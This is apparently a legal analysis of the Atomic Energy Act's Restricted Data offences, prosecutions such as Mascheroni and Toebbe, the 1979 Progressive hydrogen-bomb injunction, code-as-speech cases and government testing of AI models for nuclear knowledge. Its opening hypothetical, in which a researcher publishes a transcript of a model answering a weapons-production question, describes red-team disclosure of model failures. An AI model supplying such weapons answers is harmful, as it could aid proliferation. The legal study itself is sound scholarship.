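A person has "reason to believe" something will happen if she has grounds to expect it, regardless of what she hopes. Suppose a researcher finds that a popular model gives an accurate, detailed answer about a sensitive step in weapons production. She publishes the transcript to make the developer fix the model, and writes in her introduction that the answer would save a foreign weapons programme months of work. She does not intend to injure anyone, so section 2274(a) does not apply. But if the answer is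 Restricted Data, a prosecutor could quote her introduction to show that she had reason to believe a foreign nation would use it.

Her good faith therefore protects her from a possible life sentence, but not necessarily from a ten-year one. The warning is the point of her paper, but it is also the best evidence against her. Zhang and Henderson suggest that the government could use AI developers' public warnings about nuclear risks similarly. The researcher would be safer if she described the problem and reported how often the model answered correctly, but left out the answers.

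The wording of section 2274(b) helps publishers somewhat. It requires reason to believe that the data "will be utilized" to cause injury or secure an advantage, whereas the Espionage Act provision in the Pentagon Papers case required only that the information "could be used" in that way. Read literally, section 2274(b) requires more than the possibility that someone might misuse a paper. But on Zhang and Henderson's reading of the 1979 ruling, the court more or less assumed that the publisher had "reason to believe" once the government had shown that the information was potentially harmful.

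Other parts of the wording favour the government. The advantage can go to "any foreign nation", including an ally, and prosecutors do not have to show that the United States would be harmed. The section also does not say that the person must know the data is Restricted Data, although section 2277 addresses this for insiders. A court might still require that knowledge, since courts generally presume that Congress does not want to punish people who are unaware of the facts that make their conduct criminal. This would matter a great deal to an outsider, who cannot consult the classification guides and may not know that the data is restricted.

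### Outsiders and insiders

An outsider here is someone who has never had authorised access to Restricted Data. Sections 2274 to 2276 apply to both outsiders and insiders. Section 2277 adds a stricter duty for current and former employees of federal agencies, including DOE's predecessor and the armed forces, and for contractors, licensees and their employees.

The difference matters when no harm is likely. If a retired weapons designer describes a classified component to a trusted American friend without a clearance, he violates section 2277, because he knows that the information is Restricted Data and that his friend is not authorized to receive it. An outsider who worked out the same fact and told the same friend would not violate that section. The penalty is only a fine, but insiders can also lose a clearance or a job.

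Unlike outsiders, insiders also promise to keep information secret. *United States of America vs. Wen Ho Lee*, the indictment of a Los Alamos scientist in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico, quotes secrecy agreements that Lee signed in 1987 and 1995. He accepted that the classified information he saw would always belong to the government, and that his obligations would continue after his access ended.

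Section 2277 refers to contractors of any federal agency and their employees, and despite its purpose, it does not mention access to Restricted Data. An AI company that sells software to an agency might count as a contractor even if nobody there has ever seen such data. Congress is unlikely to have had such companies in mind in 1954, and employees would violate the section only if they knew, or had reason to believe, that they were disclosing Restricted Data. Still, a company with federal contracts should check whether the section covers its safety team.

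Section 2277 can also apply to a true outsider, because it covers "whoever conspires to communicate or to receive" Restricted Data. If an evaluator asked a former weapons designer to mark a model's answers privately, and the designer agreed to correct them using classified knowledge, prosecutors could accuse both of conspiracy if the evaluator knew the designer was doing so. Comparing the answers with a published textbook would not carry this risk.

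### How prosecutors have used the offences

The best-known prosecutions under section 2274 concern people who obtained Restricted Data through government work and passed it to someone they thought was a foreign buyer.

Pedro Leonardo Mascheroni was a physicist at Los Alamos National Laboratory, one of the main US weapons laboratories, from 1979 to 1988. His wife, Marjorie Roxby Mascheroni, worked there as a technical writer and editor until 2010, and both held security clearances. In September 2010, a grand jury charged them with communicating Restricted Data, and conspiring to do so, with intent to secure an advantage to a foreign nation. He had passed nuclear weapons data to a person he believed was a Venezuelan official. The grand jury did not accuse Venezuela of seeking or receiving anything.

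The Mascheronis pleaded guilty in June 2013 to less serious charges. According to the Justice Department's *Former Workers at Los Alamos National Laboratory Plead Guilty*, P.L. Mascheroni admitted communicating Restricted Data in 2008 and 2009 with "reason to believe" that it would be used to secure an advantage to Venezuela. He also admitted keeping national defence information, converting government property to his own use and lying to the FBI. The Justice Department's *U.S. Sentencing Memorandum as to P.L. Mascheroni, January 12, 2015* records that a judge sentenced him to 60 months in prison. His wife had received a year and a day in August 2014.

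The change from "intent" to "reason to believe" removed the possibility of a life sentence. It also shows that section 2274(b) can serve as a plea bargain for people accused of selling secrets, so a conviction under it is little evidence of how courts would treat a well-meaning publisher. Mascheroni had left the laboratory about twenty years before he passed on the data, which shows that insiders can remain exposed to prosecution long after they leave.

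Jonathan Toebbe, a Navy nuclear engineer, had access to Restricted Data on the reactors that power warships. He sent a sample to a foreign government and offered to sell more. An undercover FBI agent posing as a buyer replied and paid him $100,000 in cryptocurrency in 2021. In return, Toebbe left memory cards, one hidden in half a peanut butter sandwich, at agreed locations. His wife Diana, a schoolteacher, acted as a lookout.

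Van Tromp's *Criminal Complaint* (2021) against the Toebbes cited section 2274(a), the offence that requires intent. Each faced one count of conspiracy and two of communicating Restricted Data. They first agreed to plead guilty to the conspiracy count in exchange for about 12 to 17 years for him and three years for her. The judge rejected the agreements as too lenient, according to USNI News' *Judge Rejects Plea Deal for Submarine Spy Couple* (2022). The couple withdrew their pleas and later pleaded guilty again. The Justice Department's *Maryland Nuclear Engineer and Wife Sentenced for Espionage-Related Offenses* gives his sentence as 232 months (just over 19 years) and hers as 262 months (almost 22 years).

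The Toebbe case shows that information under the third limb of the definition, on producing energy, can lead to very long sentences even when it has nothing to do with weapon designs. Diana Toebbe's conviction also shows that the Act can punish people without authorised access of their own, although the secrets she helped to sell came from her husband's job.

A less sophisticated seller also went to prison under section 2274(b). Roy Lynn Oakley, a contract labourer at a closed plant in Tennessee, took home pieces of uranium enrichment equipment that he was supposed to destroy. The equipment itself embodied Restricted Data. According to Fox News' *Ex-Janitor Pleads Guilty in Theft of Nuclear Parts*, prosecutors accused him of trying to sell the pieces to the government of France, an American ally. The Justice Department's *Former Oak Ridge Bechtel Jacobs Employee Charged with Violating Atomic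 Energy Act* (2007) acknowledged that no foreign government or terrorist group had received them. Oakley pleaded guilty in January 2009 under an agreement for six years in prison.

Prosecutions for receiving or tampering with Restricted Data have a weaker record. In December 1999, a grand jury charged Wen Ho Lee over nuclear weapons files he had copied to unsecured computers and portable tapes at Los Alamos. BBC News' *Scientist faces nuclear charges* (1999) counted 29 charges of tampering with Restricted Data, 10 of receiving it, and 20 under the Espionage Act. Lee pleaded guilty to a single count of retaining national defence information. The government obtained no conviction in the case under section 2275 or 2276, although the Justice Department and FBI's *Statement for the Record* defended all 59 counts.

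Lee's files also show how hard it can be to tell whether something is classified. The indictment described most of them as Secret Restricted Data, but the Congressional Research Service's *China* noted that the information was not classified at the time. People could easily disagree about a chatbot transcript too, since they disagreed even about files inside a weapons laboratory.

There appears to be no public record of a court convicting an outsider for publishing nuclear information they had derived independently. The government did not prosecute Phillips, the Princeton student. It also gave up any prosecution over the hydrogen bomb article, as Judge Warren confirmed in court in September 1980, according to a U.S. House committee report.

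The lack of convictions is only modestly reassuring, because few outsiders have tested the law and the government may have had practical reasons not to prosecute. To convict a publisher, prosecutors would have to prove that the information was Restricted Data, and a public trial could confirm its accuracy to everyone who had read it. In the *Progressive* case, the government instead tried to block the article's publication.

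## The Progressive case of 1979 and whether its ruling would hold today

In 1950, without going to court, the Atomic Energy Commission persuaded *Scientific American* to change the physicist Hans Bethe's article on the hydrogen bomb, and the magazine burned 3,000 copies it had already printed. In 1979, *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly with a circulation of about 40,000, refused to make similar changes to an article, and the government sued. A federal judge blocked publication for six months. His ruling is still the only one on whether the government can use the Atomic Energy Act to stop a publisher that took no information from the government.

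### How DOE came to read the article

The magazine's editors, Erwin Knoll and Samuel Day, commissioned Howard Morland in 1978 to write about the secrecy around nuclear weapons production. Morland was a freelance journalist with an economics degree, five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry, and no security clearance. He and Day hoped that ordinary readers who understood the weapons would argue about them more, and that this would help disarmament.

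Morland spent about six months reading published sources, touring weapons plants and interviewing government employees, with DOE's permission and usually after telling people who he was and what he wanted. He never had access to classified documents, though someone may have let a classified fact slip. When Congressman Ronald Dellums sent DOE a list of questions about plutonium production on his behalf, DOE classified the questions.

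Day sent drafts to outside reviewers. One copy reached George Rathjens, a political scientist at MIT, who urged the editors not to publish and sent the draft to DOE when they dismissed his advice. Judge Warren, who heard the case, found that DOE also received a copy from Day on 27 February 1979, with a letter in which Day said that the article contained technical information on hydrogen weapons and asked the department to verify its accuracy.

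DOE's director of classification and an assistant secretary reviewed the article and decided that a significant portion was Secret Restricted Data. The general counsel called the editors on 1 March and asked them not to publish. The next day, the assistant secretary told them that DOE objected only to certain passages and offered to help rewrite them. On 7 March, the magazine's lawyer replied that the magazine would publish unless the government promptly obtained a restraining order.

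The government sued on 8 March. The only federal judge in western Wisconsin was a friend of the magazine and withdrew, so the case went to Judge Robert Warren in Milwaukee. Warren issued a temporary restraining order on 9 March, ten days after DOE received the article. He said he would think "long and hard" before giving the hydrogen bomb to Idi Amin, then the dictator of Uganda.

### The affidavits

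Warren decided the case on written statements, without hearing witnesses or letting either side cross-examine the other's experts. The Federation of American Scientists suggested that he appoint a panel of experts to advise him, but he declined because he thought a panel would only add more conflicting opinions.

The Secretaries of State and Defense swore for the government that publication would increase the risk of more countries acquiring hydrogen bombs. The most important scientific witness was Bethe, whose own article the Commission had censored in 1950. Warren quoted Bethe's view that the design concepts in the manuscript were neither in the public literature nor known to scientists outside government weapons programmes.

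The defence experts replied that others could find everything Morland had found. Theodore Postol, who worked at Argonne National Laboratory, swore that a competent physicist could derive the information from an encyclopaedia article. In May 1979 the magazine printed extracts from both sides' statements as *The United States vs. The Progressive*. One group of experts wrote there that an independent technical panel might well conclude that many competent scientists, in the United States or abroad, would reach similar results from public documents.

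Ray Kidder of the Lawrence Livermore laboratory was the defence's first witness who had designed nuclear weapons. In correspondence with Bethe that the Federation of American Scientists has put online, Kidder called the affidavit of Jack Rosengren, a government expert, "misleading and, in part, factually wrong". He thought Rosengren had frightened people by exaggerating how much the article revealed about actual American weapons. So there were weapons scientists on both sides of the dispute.

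Much of this argument took place in secret. The government classified the most important affidavits, and the court held closed hearings on them. The magazine's lawyers accepted security clearances so they could attend, on condition that they did not tell their clients what they learned. Morland and the editors refused clearances because the secrecy agreements would have restricted what they could publish, so they could not read some of the evidence about their own article.

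### Warren's reasoning

The government set out the born-secret theory in its briefs before the hearing. Goodale quoted the central passage, in which government lawyers argued that an article could be secret even if it was Morland's "original work product". They said Congress wanted sensitive information withheld until the government had a chance to assess it.

Judge Warren applied the Atomic Energy Act to Morland and so accepted the main consequence of the born-secret theory, but he never discussed the theory by name. Most of his opinion, delivered on 26 March and followed by formal findings two days later, is about the harm that publication might do. He did not hold that the article's legal status alone was enough for an injunction.

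Warren's account of that harm depended on how Morland had combined his material. He accepted that some of the information was public, but wrote that the court found "concepts within the article that it does not find in the public realm". He also gave weight to the skill needed to choose relevant facts and guess correctly, citing the physicist G. I. Taylor, who calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine. In Warren's view, an expert's deduction from a public source could be new information.

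The judge thought the article could help a medium-sized country avoid "blind alleys" and build a hydrogen bomb sooner. He did not claim that the article was enough to build one, which would also take a large industrial base and a team of talented scientists. He argued that the information could not be as easy to find as the magazine claimed, because only five countries had the hydrogen bomb some 26 years after the first American test. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a country might have the information but lack the industry or the wish to build a bomb.

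Warren also had to find that the defendants had "reason to believe" that publication would cause injury or give a foreign nation an advantage. He did, but hardly explained why. The magazine disagreed, and Knoll swore that he was convinced the article would benefit the United States. Warren's finding most likely rested on the telephone call and the meeting in early March, when officials told the editors that publication would do both. If so, DOE can largely create a publisher's or author's "reason to believe" by warning her, and the warning weakens her legal position.

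The magazine relied heavily on the Pentagon Papers case, in which the Supreme Court refused in 1971 to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from printing a classified history of the Vietnam War. Warren gave three reasons for treating the hydrogen bomb article differently. The Vietnam study dealt with events three to twenty years in the past, the government had shown little danger beyond embarrassment, and no statute had authorised an injunction. The Atomic Energy Act did authorise one against the article. Warren called the statute the "most vital" difference, but concluded that he could have issued the injunction without it.

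He then compared the consequences of getting the decision wrong. If he wrongly stopped the article, he would seriously infringe freedom of the press, but a later court could correct that. If he wrongly allowed it, he "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all", a difference he called the "disparity of risk". He added that readers did not need technical details to debate nuclear policy, so the injunction would deprive the public of little.

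Warren did not want to issue the preliminary injunction. He adjourned until two o'clock that afternoon and offered the parties mediation by a panel of five, including weapons scientists and people from the media. The magazine refused. *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb* (The Press, 1979) reports that the magazine's lawyer told the court the editors would not negotiate over their First Amendment rights, and that Warren was disappointed at having to set what might be "a dangerous precedent". He issued the injunction the same day.

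### How the government lost its case

The injunction also restricted what the editors could say about the case. In a recording from MPR (1979), a public radio network in Minnesota, Knoll explained that he could not discuss the article's specific contents, or confirm or deny what other people published on the subject. Meanwhile, Joe Manning, a reporter for the *Milwaukee Sentinel*, spent a week in public libraries and wrote his own articles about hydrogen weapons. Knoll said the magazine did not know about them until they appeared.

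Then a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union, Dmitri Rotow, found a government weapons report on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos. The government admitted that it had declassified two such reports by mistake. Both sides agreed that one of them revealed the three concepts the government called the essential secret of the hydrogen bomb. The magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction.

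Warren refused on 15 June. Any visitor to the library could have read the reports, but he held that they had never entered "the public domain" because the government had released them in error and removed them when it found out. He could not tell whether foreign scientists or spies had seen them. He dismissed Manning's articles because they mentioned relevant ideas in terms too vague and speculative to confirm anything.

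Warren borrowed his rule on the public domain from *Knopf v. Colby*, a 1975 appeals court decision under which classified information stays secret until the government officially discloses it. Applying that rule to Morland is questionable because *Knopf* concerned a book by a former CIA officer and a former State Department official who had promised to keep secrets. When such authors repeat a rumour, readers may take it as confirmation. Morland had made no such promise and had no official knowledge with which to confirm anything.

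A judge of the Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit, which covers Wisconsin, turned down most of the magazine's request for a faster appeal and left the hearing date at 10 September. The U.S. Supreme Court (1979) declined to intervene on 2 July, noting that the defendants had not objected to the earlier timetable. Morland and the editors first learned from the court that their lawyers had given up the right to a speedy appeal.

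The lawsuit also drew attention to the information it was meant to protect. In April, scientists at Argonne complained in a letter to Senator John Glenn that government affidavits had tacitly confirmed that Morland's account was substantially correct, a fact nobody could have deduced from unclassified material. DOE classified the letter, but the *Daily Californian*, a student newspaper at Berkeley, published it in full.

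Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California who collected information about nuclear weapons as a hobby, had also been following the case. He had once run a competition to design a hydrogen bomb, to be won by the first entrant whose design DOE classified. On 27 August, he wrote a long letter to Senator Charles Percy, setting out what he had deduced from public sources and accusing several prominent scientists of leaking. He had not seen Morland's article, and his design was less accurate than Morland's.

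DOE declared Hansen's letter classified and obtained a restraining order against the *Daily Californian*. But Hansen had sent copies to several newspapers, and the *Madison Press Connection* printed the letter on Sunday 16 September. The next day, the government gave up its attempt to stop Morland's article (Babcock and O'Toole, 1979, *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks*). Officials suspected that sympathetic scientists had helped the writers and asked the Justice Department to consider prosecutions.

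It is unclear why Hansen's letter ended the case when Manning's articles had not. The letter may have been more specific, and the government had treated it as classified. But the government also dropped its case a week after the date set for the appeal, when it risked losing the born-secret argument in a higher court. The editors wanted the higher court to rule on that argument. In The Progressive's *Wrestling with Leviathan*, they said they were resisting the attempt to keep some of the court papers secret permanently and to have the case declared moot, meaning that there was no longer a live dispute for a court to settle.

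The Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeals on 1 October 1979 in a one-word order. Morland's article appeared in the November issue, and he published corrections a month later, partly based on what he had learned from the case. By the time the government withdrew, *The Progressive* had spent $150,000 on lawyers, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts to Suppress*, and Knoll called the financial effect "catastrophic". Even an author who expects to win would need a way to pay for the case in the meantime.

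### Why the ruling binds no other court

Courts must follow the decisions of the courts above them. Warren was a trial judge, so his opinion does not bind other federal trial judges, even in his own district. If the Seventh Circuit had agreed with him, trial judges in Wisconsin, Illinois and Indiana would have had to follow its ruling. The Supreme Court could have settled the question for the whole country.

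His ruling was also provisional. A preliminary injunction keeps things as they are until trial, so the judge assesses only who is likely to win. Warren found that publication "would likely" violate the Act. The Supreme Court held in *University of Texas v. Camenisch* (1981) that findings made at this stage do not bind the same court at trial. The case never went to trial, and the government withdrew before an appeals court could rule on Warren's predictions.

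Parker (2009), in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, writes that the opinion "continues to provide precedent" for later decisions on classification, which is true only in a loose sense. Judges don't have to follow the opinion, but lawyers can cite it and judges may find it persuasive, particularly since they have nothing else on the point.

The injunction also bound few people, because orders of this kind apply only to the parties, their employees and agents, and people who knowingly act together with them. The *Madison Press Connection* was none of these, so it could print Hansen's letter without violating the injunction, although it still risked prosecution under the Act.

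### The Pentagon Papers standard

Any judge who hears a similar case will start with the Pentagon Papers decision, which remains the leading authority on prior restraint and national security. The precedent is awkward because the justices agreed on very little. The Court held in a short unsigned opinion that the government had not met its heavy burden of justifying the restraint, and all nine justices wrote separately.

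| Justices | When a court could stop publication |
|---|---|
| Black and Douglas | Never, or almost never |
| Brennan | When the government proves that publication must directly and immediately cause a disaster, such as the loss of a troopship |
| Stewart and White | When disclosure will surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage |
| Marshall | Not where Congress has refused to give the government that power |
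| Burger, Harlan and Blackmun (dissenting) | More readily, with greater deference to the executive |

Lawyers usually treat Justice Stewart's version as the working test. As Goodale quotes it, a court may stop publication only if disclosure "will surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". Justice Brennan repeated these words in a 1976 case and emphasized "surely".

Warren said that the government had met this test, but he left out the word "surely". He found that the article "could" help a medium-sized nation and "could" materially reduce the time it needed to build a weapon. He still found that the damage would be direct and immediate, because he counted the head start itself as the damage. A foreign government would gain that head start as soon as it read the magazine, even if it took ten years to build a weapon.

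Judge Warren's opinion is weakest on whether publication would cause immediate harm. The classic example of a permissible prior restraint comes from *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), in which the Supreme Court said that the government could stop a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime. An enemy who reads the date can sink the ship that week. Before Morland's article could hurt anyone, a foreign government would have had to decide to build a hydrogen bomb, learn something new from the article, and succeed at a huge industrial project. Warren answered that nuclear war could now start without warning, but that is true only of a country that already has the weapons.

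The statute gives the government a better argument. In the Pentagon Papers case, Justice White, joined by Stewart, objected to prior restraint only where Congress had not expressly authorised it in suitably narrow terms. Marshall also relied on Congress's refusal to grant the government this power. Section 2280 of the Atomic Energy Act does authorise injunctions. Three of the six justices in the majority might therefore have viewed the hydrogen bomb article differently, and with the three dissenters they could have formed a majority of six for an injunction.

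Even Brennan allowed that a peacetime court might suppress information that would "set in motion a nuclear holocaust". Alexander Bickel, who argued the Pentagon Papers case for the *New York Times*, reportedly said he would draw the line at the hydrogen bomb. These views explain why much of the press thought *The Progressive* would lose, though they don't show that either man would have agreed with Warren's ruling, since Brennan demanded very strong proof. Goodale thought the born-secret theory was dangerous, but even he wondered whether the magazine should avoid taking the case to a final decision.

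Two objections remain even if the statute counts as authorisation. First, Congress cannot authorise what the First Amendment forbids, so section 2280 can give the government the power to sue but cannot lower what it has to prove. Second, White wanted an "appropriately limited" authorisation, whereas the Act covers "all data" on subjects that include civilian power stations. A modern court could avoid the second problem by allowing injunctions only against publishing information that would cause serious harm, but its decision would then depend mainly on that harm and very little on the born-secret rule.

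### What courts have decided since

Later Supreme Court decisions have mostly made Warren's approach harder to defend. In June 1979, while the injunction was still in force, the Court held in *Smith v. Daily Mail* that a state could not punish a newspaper for printing truthful information of public significance that it had lawfully obtained, unless the state needed to protect an interest "of the highest order". *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001) extended similar protection to a broadcaster who aired a telephone call that somebody else had recorded illegally. These cases favour writers who, like Morland, broke no law to get their information, but they do not decide the question, because preventing nuclear war is an interest of the highest order.

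In *United States v. Stevens* (2010), the Court refused to let the government decide whether speech deserves protection by weighing its social value against its harms. Warren had done similar weighing when he ranked the right to life above freedom of the press in a "hierarchy of values". After *Stevens*, a judge would have to place nuclear information within an exception that courts already recognise, such as the one for troopships, or apply the strictest form of review.

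On appeal in 1979, the government went further and argued that the First Amendment does not protect technical data at all. That argument would probably lose today, because the Supreme Court said in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), a case about records of doctors' prescriptions, that creating and sharing information is speech.

Government insiders have fared worse in court. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court upheld a former CIA officer's duty to submit his writing for review and took away his profits from a book he published without approval. That duty came from his agreement with the agency, so the ruling does not help the government against an author who never made such an agreement.

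A more recent case shows how little an injunction may achieve, even against an insider. In June 2020, the government tried to stop a memoir by John Bolton, a former national security adviser. The judge thought Bolton had probably broken his obligations but refused the injunction because copies had already gone out around the world. In 1979, DOE learned of the article before The Progressive printed it, but an author today can post a file online in seconds, and a judge can do little about it afterwards.

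### Software as speech

Information about weapons can also be written as computer code, and two cases from the 1990s established much of the law on whether code is speech. Both concerned encryption, which the government then controlled as if it were a weapon.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. The government told him he needed a licence, because putting the program online counted as exporting it. A federal judge in California ruled in 1996 that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech. In May 1999, a Ninth Circuit panel agreed by two votes to one. It held that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint because it gave officials too much discretion, set no firm deadlines and allowed little review by the courts.

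Bernstein's victory did not last as a precedent. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the panel's opinion later that year so that a larger group of judges could hear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before they heard it. The panel's opinion and Warren's are both often cited, but each side in a new nuclear case would have one famous ruling that the court would not have to follow.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, obtained a ruling that does count as precedent. He wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court did not strike down the export rules. It said that judges should also consider what code does when a computer runs it, and that national security might outweigh the right to publish.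 It sent the case back to the trial court to consider Junger's challenge to the rules, which had since been relaxed.

Under these cases, research does not lose constitutional protection merely because it is technical or because a computer can run it. But the more it functions as a working tool, the easier it is for the government to justify restricting it. This matters most for model weights, because programmers read source code to learn how something works, but hardly anyone can learn much by reading billions of numbers. A court could treat publishing weights as speech, as supplying a machine, or as both, and no appeals court appears to have settled which.

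The reasoning in Bernstein's case also raises doubts about DOE's review rule. If the rule required "any person" with possible Restricted Data to wait for the department's approval, with no deadline and no appeal to a judge, it would have the defects that the Ninth Circuit panel found in the encryption licences. This is another reason to think a court would read the rule narrowly or refuse to enforce it against outsiders.

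### How far judges would defer to DOE

The law may matter less than judges' reluctance to contradict the government about nuclear weapons. Few judges can assess whether a paragraph would help a foreign weapons programme. Warren read every affidavit and acknowledged that wise and patriotic experts held "diametrically opposite opinions", but sided with those who predicted catastrophe.

The Supreme Court has often encouraged this caution. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), which concerned nuclear waste, it told judges to be at their most deferential when an expert agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), it accepted the government's judgement that even peaceful training for designated terrorist groups would help them, and upheld a criminal ban on such training. The second case is more relevant because the ban restricted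 speech. But the Court stressed that the ban applied only to people working with those groups and did not cover independent advocacy, which is closer to publishing an article publicly.

Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), judges no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. A court could decide for itself whether the Act's phrase "all data" covers private work and whether "communicates" includes publishing. The born-secret reading would lose some of the support it gets from being DOE's longstanding view, but the words "all data" would still support it.

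The modern case closest to Warren's reasoning involves Defense Distributed, a Texas company that posted files for 3D-printing firearms. The State Department told it to take them down under the export rules, and the company asked for a court order that would let it publish while it sued. In 2016, the Fifth Circuit refused by two votes to one. The majority did not decide whether the rules were constitutional. It reasoned that if the company published and later lost, the files would stay online forever, whereas a delay would harm the company only temporarily. At least one appeals court has therefore used reasoning like Warren's "disparity of risk", although it was refusing a publisher's request and did not have to justify a new order against a publisher.

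Griffin similarly suggests, in an article on the CIA hacking tools that WikiLeaks published as "Vault 7", that the *Progressive* ruling indicates how a court might treat such technical disclosures. That seems right for detailed working material, but it is less convincing for a report that such material exists.

### The case against the ruling and the case for it

Mary Cheh, a law professor at George Washington University, wrote one of the main academic critiques of the government's position, *The Progressive Case and the Atomic Energy Act* (1980). She warned of the dangers of letting the government control information that private people develop. The born-secret rule can bar a person from sharing something she worked out herself from library books. Quist notes that the 1946 Act and its successor were, when he wrote, the only American statutes to set up a programme to restrict the spread of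 information.

Three days before Warren ruled, Goodale raised a related objection to the government's argument that nobody had publicly put the facts together as Morland did. He observed that every invention is a combination of facts in the public domain. If combining them is enough to create a secret, the exception for public information protects people who repeat those facts but not people who reason from them. The objection also applies to Warren's ruling, which relied partly on the same argument. Defenders of the argument can reply that some combinations are dangerous, and that it would be odd for the law to protect the separate facts but not the much more useful whole. On this view, whether a combination counts as secret should depend on how much work it saves, a question of degree that Goodale's argument doesn't address.

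Critics also dislike how Warren handled risk. He compared the worst outcomes on each side without estimating how likely they were. If one outcome is the end of humanity, almost any probability above zero justifies censorship, and the government wins whenever it can describe a way for publication to lead to nuclear war. In *Note, United States v. Progressive, Inc*, Entin (1980) pointed out that the court's task was to decide whether publication was legal, not whether it was wise. Stone, in the *Indiana Law Journal*, places such cases in "a long and checkered history of allowing fear to trump constitutional values".

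Events since the article's publication give the critics some support. It remains disputed whether any new country has built a hydrogen bomb since 1979. This is only modest evidence, because few countries have tried and nobody knows how much the article helped those that did. Still, it suggests that publication did not remove the decisive obstacle to building one, contrary to Warren's fears.

The ruling's defenders have a good argument for blocking publication in advance. American courts normally punish harmful speech afterwards, so that a jury can judge what the speaker did. That works for libel, where a court can award damages, but it works badly for weapons information, because a foreign government that has read the information still has it after the author goes to prison. If the government may ever protect such information from outsiders, it has to do so before publication. Warren's order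 was also fairly narrow on paper, since it covered only the technical passages and left Morland free to attack the secrecy system.

Eugene Volokh, a First Amendment scholar, offers a more careful version of this view. In *Crime-Facilitating Speech* (2005), he argues that the law should usually protect information that could help criminals, partly because the same information helps honest people. He makes an exception for speech that could contribute to extraordinarily serious harm, such as a nuclear or biological attack. Like Warren, he takes the size of the possible harm into account, but only for a small class of information whose danger the government can demonstrate.

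Warren claimed that the public did not need the details. The magazine's reply was that Morland wanted to show that the government's secrecy did not work, and readers could not easily judge that without seeing what he had found. An AI researcher who says that a developer's safeguards have failed may face the same difficulty. This is a real drawback of removing the technical passages, but a smaller one if a trusted third party can check them privately.

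### Whether the ruling would stand

If a similar case arose now, the government would probably still get a temporary restraining order. A judge with only a day to decide and a sworn statement from the Secretary of Energy is unlikely to risk refusing. The order would last for days or weeks.

A preliminary injunction would be harder. The government would have a good chance against an author with a detailed, accurate and new account of how to build a weapon, because section 2280, the caveat in White's opinion and the Fifth Circuit's reasoning about irreversible harm would all support its case. An appeals court would probably uphold such an order on the narrow ground that the harm was grave and well proven. It would be less likely to approve Warren's opinion as written, because he relaxed the requirement of certainty and gave too little attention to how likely the harm was.

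The government would probably lose if it argued only that the information met the definition of Restricted Data. That argument would let it censor harmless facts about reactors, and even Judge Warren did not rely on it alone. The government would also struggle against an author who had repeated what was already online, despite Warren's ruling on the library reports, because an injunction has to prevent harm that would otherwise happen.

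An author who defeated an injunction could still be prosecuted under section 2274, because the government's burden is heaviest when it tries to prevent publication. In the Pentagon Papers case, Justices White and Stewart voted against stopping the newspapers from publishing but suggested that the government might still prosecute them afterwards.

An appeals court is also unlikely to settle these questions soon. McCraw and Gikow (2011), two lawyers for the *New York Times*, describe an informal bargain after the Pentagon Papers, in which the government and the press both preferred to avoid public fights over the First Amendment. In 1979, both had reason to fear a final decision, since the government might have lost the born-secret rule and the press might have lost some of its protection against prior restraint. Both still have a lot to lose. When DOE objects to a manuscript, its easiest course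 is to ask the author privately to take something out, as the Commission did with *Scientific American* in 1950, and most authors would probably agree.

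## How AI developers test models for nuclear knowledge and what they publish

An AI developer can avoid much of the risk of a dispute like the one over Morland's article by letting the government test its models for nuclear knowledge and decide what to release. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began working this way with NNSA in 2024. The arrangement has a precedent from the 1960s, when a government weapons laboratory tested how far people could get towards a bomb using only published sources.

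### The Nth Country Experiment

In the 1950s, American intelligence analysts asked which country would be the fourth to build nuclear weapons. After France tested one in 1960, they began to worry about an unspecified "Nth country" instead. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. Most of these countries would have no access to American secrets, so it mattered how much they could work out from the open literature.

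The weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began the Nth Country Experiment in the spring of 1964. The laboratory asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a "credible" nuclear weapon without using classified information, according to the National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that publishes declassified documents. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They could use the laboratory's computers and ask for unclassified technical help. The rules called for a weapon with a "militarily significant" yield, meaning that even a few would give a small country more influence in its foreign relations.

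Many people at Livermore already knew how to design a bomb, and one of them could have given something away through a facial expression. The laboratory therefore kept the physicists apart from the rest of the staff and had them communicate with the supervising committee only in writing. DOE's no-comment policy is based on similar reasoning.

The laboratory planned for one year, but the work took about three. The physicists passed over a type of weapon they could have designed much sooner because they thought the harder type had more potential and was a more appealing problem. Two critics of the experiment remarked that a real government might care more about quick results. The design had a "hypothetical test" in April 1967. Dobson and Selden learned that it would have worked only after their final briefing at Livermore, when James Frank, a veteran weapons designer, told them it would have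 made "a pretty impressive bang". The explosion would have been of the same order of magnitude as the one at Hiroshima.

The result is evidence about highly trained physicists, not about anyone with access to a library. When someone asked at a briefing whether any three physicists would have succeeded, Frank suggested not, because the participants were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. They also produced only a design, and they assumed that their imaginary country had laboratories, factories and a supply of plutonium. The laboratory's report identified the plutonium as the main expense. It estimated that the plutonium facilities would cost about $60 million at the time, and assumed that several hundred people would run them.

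Under the born-secret rule, any weapon design the project's physicists produced from public sources would be Restricted Data, so Livermore gave them clearances at the start. This avoided the situation Quist describes, in which a person creates information that she is not allowed to possess.

Officials treated only two facts about the experiment as unclassified: that the physicists used only unclassified sources, and that they succeeded. Any further detail was Secret Restricted Data. A later report by the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory, as Livermore was then called, lists the physicists' full December 1966 account as a classified document with an unclassified title.

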